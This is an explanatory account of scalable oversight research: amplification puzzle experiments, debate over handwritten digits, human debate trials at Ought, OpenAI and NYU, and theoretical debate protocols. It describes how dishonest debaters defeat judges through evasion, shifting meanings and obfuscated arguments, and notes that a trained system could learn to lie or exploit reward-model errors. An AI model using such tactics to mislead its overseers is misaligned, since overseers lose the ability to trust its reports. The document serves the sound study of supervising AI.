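That saving required roughly twice as much computation in total. Each of the team's answers took between three and ten calls to both X and H′, and X trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as training on them.

X learns from a team that includes X, so a bad stretch of training could have spoiled the answers it learned from next. To reduce this risk, the researchers gave the team a running average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one. The experiment's main result was that training stayed stable on all five puzzles.

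### The simplifications

OpenAI described the puzzles as "simple toy algorithmic domains", and Christiano and colleagues listed four ways in which they had made the problem easier:

- A program replaced the person. The experiments therefore "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", in the paper's words. They also leave open whether a model could learn the messier ways in which people would split such tasks.
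- Every puzzle has an answer that a program can compute. This made the experiments cheap to run and easy to score, but the method is meant for tasks without such answers.
- X learned by copying the team's answers. For many important uses, the researchers expected to train a reward model on the team's judgements and then train X to score well. X would then have a reason to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which a model that only copies answers does not have.
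- The training questions already included the subquestions. If the researchers had drawn the number of steps evenly from 2 to 63, only about 3% of the permutation questions would have asked for two or three steps, where learning has to begin. They chose the mixture so that a fifth of them did. On a real task, somebody would have to work out a suitable mixture without knowing in advance what H would ask.

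These choices largely settle what happened to amplification's five assumptions.

| Assumption | Fate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A person with several copies of the system does better than one copy | Supplied | The program already contained a way of splitting each puzzle that works |
| 2. Amplification preserves alignment | Supplied | If the copies reply correctly, the program's rules produce a correct answer |
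| 3. Distillation preserves alignment | Redefined | The researchers measured how accurately X answered, not what it was trying to do |
| 4. The amplified overseer is smart enough to supervise | Dropped | The team gave X answers to copy and never had to notice anything harmful in X |
| 5. Training covers the questions and subquestions that matter | Supplied | The researchers chose the mixture of questions to ensure it |

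X had not seen the test puzzles before, but they were of the same kinds and sizes as the training puzzles. The experiment therefore did not test assumption 16, that good behaviour continues in situations training did not cover.

### An overseer that makes mistakes

Unlike a person in its place, the program H never made a mistake. Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan, set out to study the effects of such mistakes using the code from the amplification paper. In his plan, *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he asked when amplification raises the failure rate and when it lowers it. The answer would help show whether amplification always needs a separate procedure for making the team more reliable. Möhn planned to add errors to the overseer and to replace copying with reinforcement learning.

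Christiano paid for nine months of work. Möhn first tested a tiny model on easy puzzles, still using the original copying method, and found that X could become more reliable than the team it learned from. This can happen when the team's errors are random, because a model that learns the general rule will not reproduce every exception to it. But people's errors are often systematic. An expert who always leaves out maintenance costs when comparing transport plans would teach X to leave them out too.

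Möhn thought these tests offered few insights, and the project went no further. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn explained that the results were not strong enough for Christiano to continue funding the project, and that two other funds had turned down applications. The reinforcement learning part would have been more informative, because a system trained that way can learn to seek out an overseer's mistakes.

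### Debate over handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small image-recognition program, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six.

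In an example from Irving and colleagues, the picture shows a 5 and the liar says it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would fit either digit. The honest debater then reveals pixels at the top right, where a 6 usually has no ink. The judge scores every digit based on the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

Before the debates, the researchers trained the judge on pictures with known labels, showing it four or six pixels picked at random from the pen strokes. They left it unchanged during the debates, since further training would have required the correct label for each picture, and debate is supposed to work without those labels.

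Another version of the experiment did not require the liar to name a digit. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar names no digit | Honest wins, liar names a digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The most direct comparison is the rise from 59.4% to 74.4%, because in both cases the judge sees six pixels and chooses among ten digits. The only difference is who picked the pixels. Even when an opponent trying to mislead the judge picked half of them, the judge did better than with random ones.

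In the games behind the 88.9% figure, the judge compared only the two digits the debaters named. A coin flip would win a single game like this half the time, but the researchers played a separate game against each of the nine possible lies for every picture, and counted a picture as a win only if the honest debater beat all nine. However, the honest debater knew which lie it was facing and could choose different pixels against each one. The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% therefore reflects both better-chosen pixels and a change in the question put to the judge.

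Having to name a digit in advance hurts the liar because a vague lie is easier to defend. Otherwise, the liar could start with pixels that fit a 3, a 5 or an 8, and settle on one after seeing the honest debater's choices. The rule has the same purpose as the one that stops Alice from switching to Hawaii in the holiday debate.

The order of play also mattered. The percentages in the table are averages over both orders. With four pixels and no named lie, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when it went first, barely better than the judge did with random pixels, and 68.4% when it went second.

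### How the debaters chose their pixels

A search program chose the debaters' moves. Before each move, it tried out 10,000 continuations of the game, got the judge's verdict on each, and concentrated on the most promising moves. It had unlimited access to the actual judge and the actual picture. Irving and colleagues wanted to approximate the best possible play, so that a poor result would reflect a problem with the game rather than badly trained players. Because the debaters were not trained, the experiment gives no evidence that training would find such play.

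The debaters also could not lie about a pixel. The liar's only false statement was the digit it named, and after that it could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal. Irving and colleagues pointed out that debate needs some guarantee of this kind, because two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. But debaters using ordinary language can invent facts and misquote sources, and the digit game did not test how well a judge would cope with that.

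The rules also made some lies hard to refute. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, and most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The best way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to point to the gap where an 8 would have ink, but the honest debater couldn't reveal blank pixels. Irving and colleagues thought this restriction probably explained the pattern. If so, a lie can succeed because the rules prevent the honest debater from giving the right reply, even when it knows what that reply is.

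A more serious limitation is that the experiment used random pixels as the comparison. Without debate, a developer would let one AI system make its case unopposed rather than show the judge random evidence. That system might pick very informative pixels or very misleading ones. The experiment didn't include this condition, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent. Later experiments with language models added this condition and called it consultancy.

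The digit game also introduced a substitution that many later debate experiments would use, which Irving and colleagues described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The whole picture stood for a body of information too large for a person to take in, and each pixel for one point in a discussion, although anyone who could see the whole picture would recognise the digit at once.

Debate's own assumptions fared better than amplification's, in that the results could have refuted two of them.

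| Assumption | Fate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Tested | With six pixels and a named digit, honesty won on 88.9% of pictures before this judge |
| 7. Both players are honest when neither can gain by changing strategy | Tested indirectly | The researchers assigned the roles, but the results show how often a lie would have paid |
| 8. Training finds good enough play and stays there | Supplied | A search program replaced training |
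| 9. People can judge where a debate ends up | Redefined | The judge was an image-recognition program |
| 10. The debaters are about equally strong | Supplied | Both used the same search |
| 11. Debate produces systems as capable as other training does | Dropped | The researchers trained no debaters to compare |

On the 11.1% of pictures where honesty lost, a player trained only to win would have learned to lie.

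### Cats, dogs and a single pixel

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play all three parts. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge, who can't see the photograph, has to decide which animal it shows. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles on the photograph, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater can reveal one pixel per debate, and the website guarantees that this pixel is genuine.

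In their example, Alice truthfully says that the picture is a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob, who has to argue that it is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits everything said so far. Eventually the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice wins by revealing it.

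Revealing one pixel is enough because the debaters seldom have to do it. If Alice misstates a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win the debate. Because of this threat, the judge can accept the many statements that Bob leaves unchallenged, even though nobody has checked them. This works only if Bob knows whether each statement is true, which is easy when he can see the image.

The researchers played this game informally at OpenAI and reported that the honest player usually won. They often limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie on the spot. A capable AI system might not have this difficulty, so the honest player's success may partly reflect the limits of human liars. The researchers published no count of wins and left a formal experiment to later work.

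They also acknowledged that someone could accept that debate works for questions about cats and dogs and still doubt that it would work for complex moral questions, where a judge may start with a mistaken conviction. To test this, they suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and measuring whether the bias shrinks as the debate grows from one step to two or three.

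## Experiments with people in the place of AI systems

The puzzle and digit experiments used programs as overseers, so they could not show whether people can split up hard questions or judge arguments about them. Language models were still too weak to fill the AI systems' roles. Researchers at the nonprofit Ought, at OpenAI and later at New York University therefore had people play the AI systems as well as the judge.

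### The case for human stand-ins

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers can test whether people can judge debates before AI debaters are available. Two people can argue in front of a third, with no machine learning involved. Training methods will change before capable AI debaters arrive, but the judges will still be human, so some of what researchers learn about judges should remain true.

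Irving and Askell thought of debate as an amplifier. It would help a judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would do worse, because debaters who want to win would learn to confirm it. They guessed that some threshold of ability separates the two cases, and they did not know which side most people fall on.

Choosing the questions is hard. The wrong answer has to sound plausible to the judge, and the judge must be able to check a few facts. The full argument should also be too long for one debater to write out, because otherwise the judge could read it. And, as in the cat-and-dog game, judges should not be able to spot a human liar from slow answers.

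Irving and Askell's informal trials on theoretical computer science show how easily the debate format can decide the outcome. In one trial, even the layperson who had been present for the debate misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. In the next trial the judge could interrupt with questions, and everyone who later read the transcript picked the honest debater.

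One objection is that people and AI systems may fail in different ways. Irving and Askell worried that honesty could win because experts have more practice telling the truth about their subject than lying about it, a reason that would not apply to a trained AI system. They hoped that comparisons between formats would carry over to AI systems better than absolute scores would. A critic in the online discussion of the paper doubted even that, because an AI system with different strengths might need different rules.

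Irving and Askell trusted negative results more than positive ones because they expected alignment to get harder as systems improve. If people can already fool a judge, a more capable liar probably can too. But this reasoning is incomplete because the honest debater would also be more capable and might find a reply that no human debater thought of.

### Ought and factored cognition

Ought studied what it called factored cognition, which it described as breaking the thinking behind a difficult question into small pieces that people can supervise without knowing the big picture (Ought, 2018). Amplification needs something like this to be possible, because each copy of the AI system receives only its own subquestion.

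In an early trial called relay programming, a team worked on a difficult mathematical programming problem, but each member had only ten minutes before handing over to the next. One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document listing everything earlier participants had tried, with no clear next step, and spent the whole ten minutes reading it. The same person made the most progress when there was a small, separate job to do, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The teams struggled, but the reason may have been the choice of problems, the mix of people or the software, so the relay is weak evidence about decomposition itself.

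In its next experiments, Ought asked people to complete a task by delegating parts of it. In March 2019 it switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers somebody else had produced. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and if an expert can already answer well, there is no point in rebuilding the answer from parts. Any interesting task also required an enormous tree of subtasks. Finally, a demonstration shows an AI system what to do but not how bad each departure from it would be, whereas an evaluation can serve directly as a reward.

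In the new design, a judge had to answer a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album, while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to get a wrong answer accepted, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge then used the same procedure to decide which answer was honest. The process ended only when a judge could choose without asking more questions.

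By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. It had hoped participants would discover good strategies by playing, but the strategies they found were mostly specific to the rules and to music reviews. The trees were also still too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought responded by having the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which made the game much more like debate.

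### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

Ought (2020) then ran a smaller experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or at least 90% confident that it was false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then built a short argument for it from subclaims and quotations, and a second expert picked quotations that undermined each step.

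Each judge saw only one step of the argument, not the review or the other steps. Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations for and against it. Others assumed that all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgments of arguments for 49 claims, 24 of them true. The researchers wanted above all to avoid accepting false claims, so they looked for the rule that accepted the most true claims, provided that at least 80% of the claims it accepted were true.

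| What the judges had to go on | Share of all claims classified correctly | Share of true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 69% | 42% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose each rule after seeing the judgments. People who saw only the claim were guessing, and they got 20 of 51 claims right when they had to choose between true and false. Yet a rule fitted to their guesses still scores 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. For the longest arguments, the best rule in effect rejected a claim if roughly the most sceptical judge of any step rated that step below 23%. Three other rules scored 67%, 59% and 55% on the same judgments. Ought concluded that the method can pick out some bad arguments but is brittle, and that the results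 do not show whether adding subclaims helped.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing what they read, even when it was false. They often did not notice that evidence was missing. For example, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. The review made this clear over several paragraphs, but no short quotation did, and a rebuttal could consist only of quotations. Similarly, the honest debater in the digit game could not point to the blank pixels that would have exposed a false 8.

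Requiring every step to pass also leads judges to reject some true claims. If judges wrongly failed one valid step in ten, an argument with four valid steps would pass only 66% of the time. A longer argument can make each step easier to judge, but it also gives the judges more chances to make a mistake, so decomposition helps only if the steps get easier fast enough. This experiment was too small to show whether they do. Its claims were also close to the text, and Ought's staff had chosen them to suit short arguments.

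The 2020 report called for deeper arguments, claims chosen independently of the arguments, and an analysis fixed in advance. Ought turned instead to forecasting tools and then to Elicit, an AI assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Its staff later explained that forecasters were often held back more by research and reasoning than by a lack of forecasting software, and that building a product gave the staff quicker feedback. They kept the idea of decomposition. To decide whether a medical trial was double-blind, for example, Elicit might check whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. But a useful research assistant doesn't have to withstand an expert trying to mislead it, so Elicit's success would not settle the question behind the earlier experiments.

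### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its debates in the second half of 2019, starting with a conventional design. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debaters taking turns to write up to 350 characters and online workers judging the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare these judges with people who had seen no arguments and with people who had seen one explanation, right or wrong.

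The online workers tended to rush. The researchers brought in better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably, which persuaded the researchers to set a much higher standard, that judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. In the theory of debate, honesty has a systematic advantage, and the researchers wanted that advantage to be large enough to see without statistics. The standard was also quicker to apply, since they could change the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win.

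They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require an understanding of concepts but little calculation. One puzzle asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because the floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. Experienced debaters could be confident of such answers while judges remained confused.

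Barnes and colleagues had also tried hiding a text from the judge. They preferred physics because the judge had to deal with unfamiliar concepts, which is closer to a capability gap. To keep that gap, they later accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

The results are a sequence of failures and repairs, without win rates for each set of rules, so it is hard to say how much any repair helped. Working this way also meant that people who understood the game well were always looking for ways to break it, an advantage few later experiments share.

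The first failure was evasion. An honest debater needs to direct the judge to the flaw in the false argument. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The other debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a different one. Judges lost track of which points had been answered, and the debaters ended up repeating their most persuasive lines.

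Dishonest debaters also won by controlling the framing. They divided up the problem incorrectly and then made statements that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking this framing did worse than one who made a positive case.

New rules addressed both problems. Both debaters now made their arguments at the same time, each with two to four claims, and then objected to parts of each other's argument. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. The next round was only about one challenged objection, and to be safe, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which one. The judge decided the debate on the last round alone. Debaters could no longer change the subject when an objection became awkward, and both had to defend a case of their own.

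### Ambiguity and cross-examination

The stricter format exposed a third failure. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, so debaters could not define everything, and the dishonest debater could decide later what a phrase had meant.

In another version of the iceberg puzzle, air escapes from a bubble in the ice. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and water spills over the edge of the tub. This argument uses "the iceberg" in two senses. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that does not make the water spill. The water would spill if the ice and air together displaced more, but they do not. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made that step true. The honest debater did not have enough space to explain the switch, and judges often did not follow the explanation.

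The remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater at each statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent is attacking, so it cannot tailor its answer.

In an example based on one from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters disagree about how many primes there are up to 10. There are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater says there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks a saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, the second count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If it answers yes, both counts are right, but the total includes 5 twice. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

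Because people, unlike AI systems, cannot be copied, the researchers had to improvise a form of cross-examination for human debaters. Debaters told each other beforehand what they meant by their terms, and if an answer came as a surprise, the opponent could return to the earlier round and replay it. The researchers also proposed teams of two, in which a partner who had seen only the early part of the debate would answer the question. The first method relies on the debaters' good faith, which is part of what cross-examination is meant to enforce and cannot be assumed of a dishonest AI system.

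In theory, cross-examination also extends the problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may have exponentially long proofs, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without cross-examination, debate is limited because the judge cannot read a long description of each intermediate step. With it, copies of a debater that must answer consistently can replace that description.

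*Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, lists further repairs, including one for how probabilities are judged. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater gives that figure while the other says 99.99%. A judge who rewards whichever figure was closer to the outcome will prefer the exaggeration 98% of the time. The researchers proposed a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily. One such penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability that a debater gave to what actually happened. The average penalty is about 0.10 for the honest debater and 0.18 for the exaggerator, so the honest debater scores better overall despite losing most individual comparisons.

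### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes, who led the work with Christiano, ran into the failure that the rules did not fix while playing both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was sure that both jets would travel equally far without friction, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one jet would travel farther. Playing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

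Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument: it contains a fatal error, and neither debater knows where. They give a recipe for making one in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend F, which is false. The debater picks a statement A that, as far as either side knows, has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

- (1) A is true.
- (2) If A is true, then F is true.

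The two claims together prove F. In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if A is true, claim 2 is false, and if A is false, claim 1 is false. Exactly one claim is wrong, but the honest debater does not know which.

The dishonest debater now defends each claim in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that are also as likely to be true as false:

- (1.1) If B is true, then A is true.
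- (1.2) If claim 1.1 is true, then A is true.
- (2.1) If C is true, then claim 2 is true.
- (2.2) If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2 is true.

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 prove claim 1, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 prove claim 2. Again exactly one of the four is false:

| Is A true? | Is B or C true? | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | 2.1 |
| Yes | C is false | 2.2 |
| No | B is true | 1.1 |
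| No | B is false | 1.2 |

Each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims at the lowest level, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, so an honest debater who has to guess which claim to pursue in each round has about a 0.1% chance of reaching the false one. If the honest debater misses it, the debate ends on a true claim and the dishonest debater wins.

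This bare version wouldn't persuade anyone. In the physics debates, the dishonest debater used statements that sounded relevant and had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied.

A judge might reasonably refuse to trust any long argument of this sort, but honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano expanded two of their honest arguments less than halfway and had around 30 claims in each. At the bottom of an argument, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to reach the right verdict, where the two debaters differed by only a few percentage points. The honest debater may also know that an argument is suspicious from an instinct acquired by solving many physics problems, but be unable to justify this to a layperson.

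The debate about counting primes already showed this weakness, since Bob needed unlimited computing power to be sure of disputing the right range. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters would have enough insight to find the error without unlimited computing power. If debaters are restricted to polynomial time, the theoretical guarantee shrinks from NEXP to MA. MA is roughly the class of problems for which one debater can write out a complete proof short enough for the judge to check with the help of some random numbers. The interactive debate then adds little, because the judge could read the proof instead.

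Amplification has the same difficulty, although it has no dishonest debater. Barnes explained in the discussion of the report that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model cannot answer. Suppose the human H asks the model X whether A is true and whether A implies F, and X says yes to both. Each answer is plausible, and H correctly infers F from them, but F is false. H could distinguish this decomposition from a sound one only by expanding the whole tree, which amplification is supposed to avoid. Training would then teach the next X to give the false answer.

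The finding counts against assumption 6, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for arguments that are large compared with what the debaters can search. How often this would matter is less certain. Barnes said the team had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, and the problem might be different for AI debaters with other abilities. Barnes and Christiano thought theory or machine learning experiments would teach them more than further human debates. Theorists later designed new versions of debate to deal with obfuscation.

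### Hidden stories at New York University

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University again used hidden texts and compared groups of judges. They had people who knew a long passage write one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage were no more accurate with the arguments than without them, but short extracts that a person had selected from the passage helped.

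When each side writes only one argument, neither answers the other as they would in a debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, a second study from the same year, added a round of counter-arguments. Judges again did about equally well with and without the arguments.

Michael and colleagues got a different result in 2023, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges chose between two answers to a question about a story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they revealed. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time with debate and 74% of the time with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The difference was statistically significant, and debates were 68% as long as consultancies.

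Several things had changed at once. The debates could continue for many turns, so an honest debater had time to respond to a misleading quotation. The judge took part in the exchange instead of reading a finished pair of arguments, which Irving and Askell's trials had already suggested might matter. Parrish and colleagues had also asked whether arguments add anything to what a judge can work out alone, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed advisers are better than one unreliable adviser. Debate could be better than one unreliable adviser and still add nothing to what a judge can work out alone. But a judge choosing blindly between two answers would be right half the time, so the 84% accuracy is unlikely to be due only to a weak comparison.

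Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the judges' errors in human debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which more skilled debaters might avoid. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from advisers withholding relevant evidence from the judge, a problem that greater skill would make worse. They also ran sessions with AI debaters, which were less skilled than the people. As expected, greater skill went with better verdicts in debate and worse ones in consultancy. If the trend continued, debate's advantage would grow as AI systems became more capable.

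OpenAI's researchers would still have counted 84% as a failure. They had wanted more than 90%, within ten minutes, on questions whose concepts the judge did not understand, and they had rejected hidden texts as a less demanding test. The NYU group set a lower standard but measured it properly, using a comparison condition that OpenAI had planned and then dropped. In 2025, researchers still disagreed about which standard a debate experiment should meet.

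A hidden story also gives the honest debater something to quote. Barnes had no such sentence to use against the argument about the pipes.

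## How theorists revised debate after the human experiments

In the debate about the two pipes, Barnes was fairly sure that an argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. An honest debater in the 2018 theorem does not have this problem, because Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Theorists have since changed the rules of debate and what they assume about the debaters.

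### Cross-examination and NEXP

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity in the physics debates. It also extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP by letting a debater defend an exponentially long proof without presenting it to the judge.

Suppose the proof has 2^100 lines, and whether a line is correct depends on only a few others. Bob names one line he says is wrong, which takes just 100 bits. The judge asks one copy of Alice what that line contains and asks other copies about the lines it depends on. Each copy hears only a line number, so together their answers describe a single fixed text. If the answer to the original question is "yes", Alice can base every reply on a genuine proof. If it is "no", any text she might have in mind contains a faulty line, and Bob can name it.

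The drawback is that Bob's task is harder, since he may have to find one faulty line among 2^100. This left the theory even further from a debater in Barnes's position.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's work. In its model, a task is a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out. Some steps require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The model represents this judgement with an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. The debaters can predict the oracle's answers from their training, so only the judge's questions to it require human time.

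Alice argues that the answer to a question is "yes" and Bob argues that it is "no". A good protocol needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the answer is "no" and Bob is honest, Alice wins with probability at most s, whatever she does.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. The honest player must work in polynomial time, while the dishonest player may have unlimited computing power. This is a precise version of assumption 6, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

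In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the task, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step. Bob's job is manageable because he can follow the same instructions and look for a place where his work differs from Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if the task takes time T, the honest player needs only O(T log T) time, which is slightly more than doing the task. The number of questions that need human judgement stays constant however large T becomes.

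Human raters do not always agree, so another version of the protocol allows for random variation in their answers. Suppose Alice is reviewing the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters about that study, and Alice wins if their answers come close enough to her prediction.

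Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assumed that if every probability of a "yes" from the oracle shifts by at most δ, the probability of a "yes" at the end shifts by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows with K² rather than with T, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the judge in their protocol uses roughly 20 million answers to check Alice's figure to within about 1/600. A practical version could presumably accept less precision.

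The larger drawback is that Alice must write out an argument that people could check in full. This removes obfuscation, since Bob can inspect every line, but writing such an argument may be impossible for the questions that matter most. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post, considers a model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data. Justifying that rule in a form people could check might take an argument as long as the data itself.

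An obvious remedy is for Alice to write a short argument whose steps only an AI system can judge, then expand only the step that Bob disputes. If the short argument has a million steps and each expands into a million more, she writes two million steps instead of a trillion. But Bob still has to know which step to dispute, so the obfuscation problem returns.

The post explores one possible solution, in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. If she claims to know that a huge number has no factors in certain ranges, he can multiply two primes himself and ask a fresh copy of her about the product. This works only if Bob can invent questions that look just like the disputed ones and whose answers he knows. The post gives a counterexample from cryptography in which inventing even one such question is infeasible.

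Brown-Cohen and colleagues used two competing debaters because the classic theorems about a single prover fail when a computation includes a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) later replaced the debaters with a single prover, again for computations that use human judgement.

### Probabilities in place of refutations

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, stopped requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true. The debate goes as follows:

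1. Alice answers "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw using Bob's probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice earns a small opening payment if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
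4. A random draw using these new probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and so gives a new answer to the question. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

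Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Her payment in each round after the opening is

payment = a × (outcome − p) / ρ^k

where p is Bob's earlier probability and the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The number a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The number k counts the rounds still to come, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. Later rounds pay more, so an honest Alice can recover earlier losses once Bob's lie meets a human judgement.

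Suppose eight of twelve studies support a drug, and the question is whether most of them do. A person can check one study, and ρ is 4. Alice truthfully answers "yes". Bob lies and gives "yes" a probability of 0, so Alice gets no opening reward. She says his probability is too low and makes one subclaim for each study.

If Bob now tells the truth about the studies, the outcome is "yes" and Alice earns (1 − 0)/4 = 1/4. To stay consistent with his lie, he must instead say that at most six of the eight studies support the drug. The least conspicuous way is to say that two, chosen at random, do not, which gives each study a 3/4 probability of supporting it. Alice earns nothing in this round, but she picks one study and says that 3/4 is too low. A person reads that study and finds that it supports the drug, so Alice earns 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

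Bob loses 1/4 either way. If he had been honest from the start, he would have lost only the opening payment of 1/16.

Suppose Alice lies by saying that a huge number N is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that N is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false. In the older recursive game, Bob would have to say which one, and he would probably guess wrong.

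Here, Bob gives "N is prime" a probability of 0. He says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. His figures are consistent, and Alice earns nothing from the comparison. Suppose that she then picks a range, says that 90% is too low, and a judge is able to check it. Nine times in ten she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing:

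0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also averages zero. Alice can average more than zero only if she has some idea which range contains the factor, and in that case she knows something about where the flaw is.

### Stability, soundness and completeness

The protocol works for honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its main answer is wrong with probability at most ρε when the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors depend on one another. In the drug example, Bob had to be wrong by 1/4 about each of eight studies to make the main answer certainly wrong, so ρ is 4.

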